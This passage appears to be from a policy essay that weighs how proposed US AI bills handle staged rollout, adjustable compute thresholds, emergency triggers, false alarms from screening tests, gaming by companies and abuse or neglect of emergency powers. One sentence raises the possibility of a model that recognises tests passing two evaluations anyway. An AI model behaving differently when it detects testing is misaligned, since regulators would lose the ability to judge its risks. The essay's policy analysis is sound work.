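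Stages therefore work well for finding harms that are fairly common and survivable, but poorly for finding out whether one user in ten million will start an epidemic. That risk has to be addressed before the first stage, through laboratory tests and limits on what the model will do.

Legislators also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let through whatever it hasn't reviewed, and if silence counts as refusal, it will block it. Legislators could choose between these defaults according to how easily the company's next step could be reversed. Silence could allow a company to double the number of customers using a model it runs on its own servers, but not to publish the model's weights.

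### Limits that loosen

A government can also start with a strict limit and relax it in response to new evidence, as in the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. The danger is that the limit might move in only one direction.

The FRONTIER Act has this fault. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the new Commerce office would review that threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. The bill requires the office to consider improvements in training efficiency. If efficiency doubled every year, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a quarter of the computing power, and the office could not lower the threshold to cover the new model.

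The Kill Switch Act lets officials revise its definitions every year in either direction. But its starting threshold is computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the threshold rises even if nobody decides to raise it.

A limit is easier to correct if regulators can both tighten and loosen it, though tightening it does not undo what companies did while it was loose. Regulators should therefore first relax the rules on products that can be recalled. For example, they can allow wider access to a hosted model early and wait much longer before letting the developer publish its weights.

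### Late triggers and false alarms

Any trigger may come too late. Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill may already allow more than its supporters think. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is not near. A model on sale that could plausibly help a novice release a pathogen would qualify even if nobody had tried to use it that way. A court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, so Congress should state which meaning it intends.

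The problem is much worse in the Kill Switch Act. Its emergency orders require an incident outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the dangerous test result in the worked case would not trigger one. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face attack might not have triggered one either, because it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the drafters could not have had the attack in mind.

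An earlier trigger catches more dangers but also produces more false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. It flags 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. A government that banned every flagged model would ban more than five safe ones for each dangerous one.

The government could instead hold all 116 models for a few weeks and give them a second, independent test of the same accuracy. About 16 dangerous models and 10 safe ones would fail again. The government would then keep far fewer safe models off the market, but it would also clear about two dangerous models that the first test had caught. A provisional order followed by a final one works the same way. A low standard of evidence is reasonable for a short hold, but a long suspension needs a higher one.

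The second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A model that can recognise tests might pass both.

### Gaming the thresholds

Companies will look for ways to stay just outside any rule. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Broadband Breakfast reads this as revenue from the system itself. On that reading, a new model would be exempt at first, however powerful it was.

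The FRONTIER Act is harder to evade in this respect, because its emergency power covers every developer of a model above the computing threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. The Act also counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning, so a developer could not avoid the law by splitting training into two parts.

Assessors are a weaker point. Developers would choose and pay them, and could prefer the ones that found the fewest problems. The bill would revoke an assessor's licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it. But it would protect assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The new office could order a second assessment at any time to check the first, which would be a good safeguard if the office had staff able to judge the results. Having the government assign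 assessors would remove the developer's choice.

### Abuse and disuse

Officials could also abuse a standby power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary issues the order, appoints the hearing officer and makes the final decision. The Secretary must consult the expert who runs the new office but may overrule them. A 45-day suspension just before a major launch could hurt a company badly, so a Secretary might be able to extract a favour just by threatening one.

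The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could not enforce an ordinary executive order that gave this reason. But the rule covers only restrictions made for that reason, so officials who said they were protecting trade secrets or keeping technology from foreigners might still use export law, as they did in June. To prevent this, Congress would also have to limit export controls on AI models.

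Officials could also fail in the opposite way, by never using the power, and critics already expect this under Anthropic's draft. Officials have a reason to hesitate under any design. If they suspend a safe model, its customers will complain the same day, but if they leave a risky one on sale, probably nothing will happen while they are in office.

A power can be useful even if officials never invoke it, since developers may test more carefully to avoid an order. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an unused power is deterring developers or officials are neglecting it. The FRONTIER Act makes this even harder because it requires the assessor to refer a danger to the Secretary but doesn't require the Secretary to reply. If the Secretary had to answer every referral in writing within a few days and send the answer to Congress, others could examine any decision not to act.
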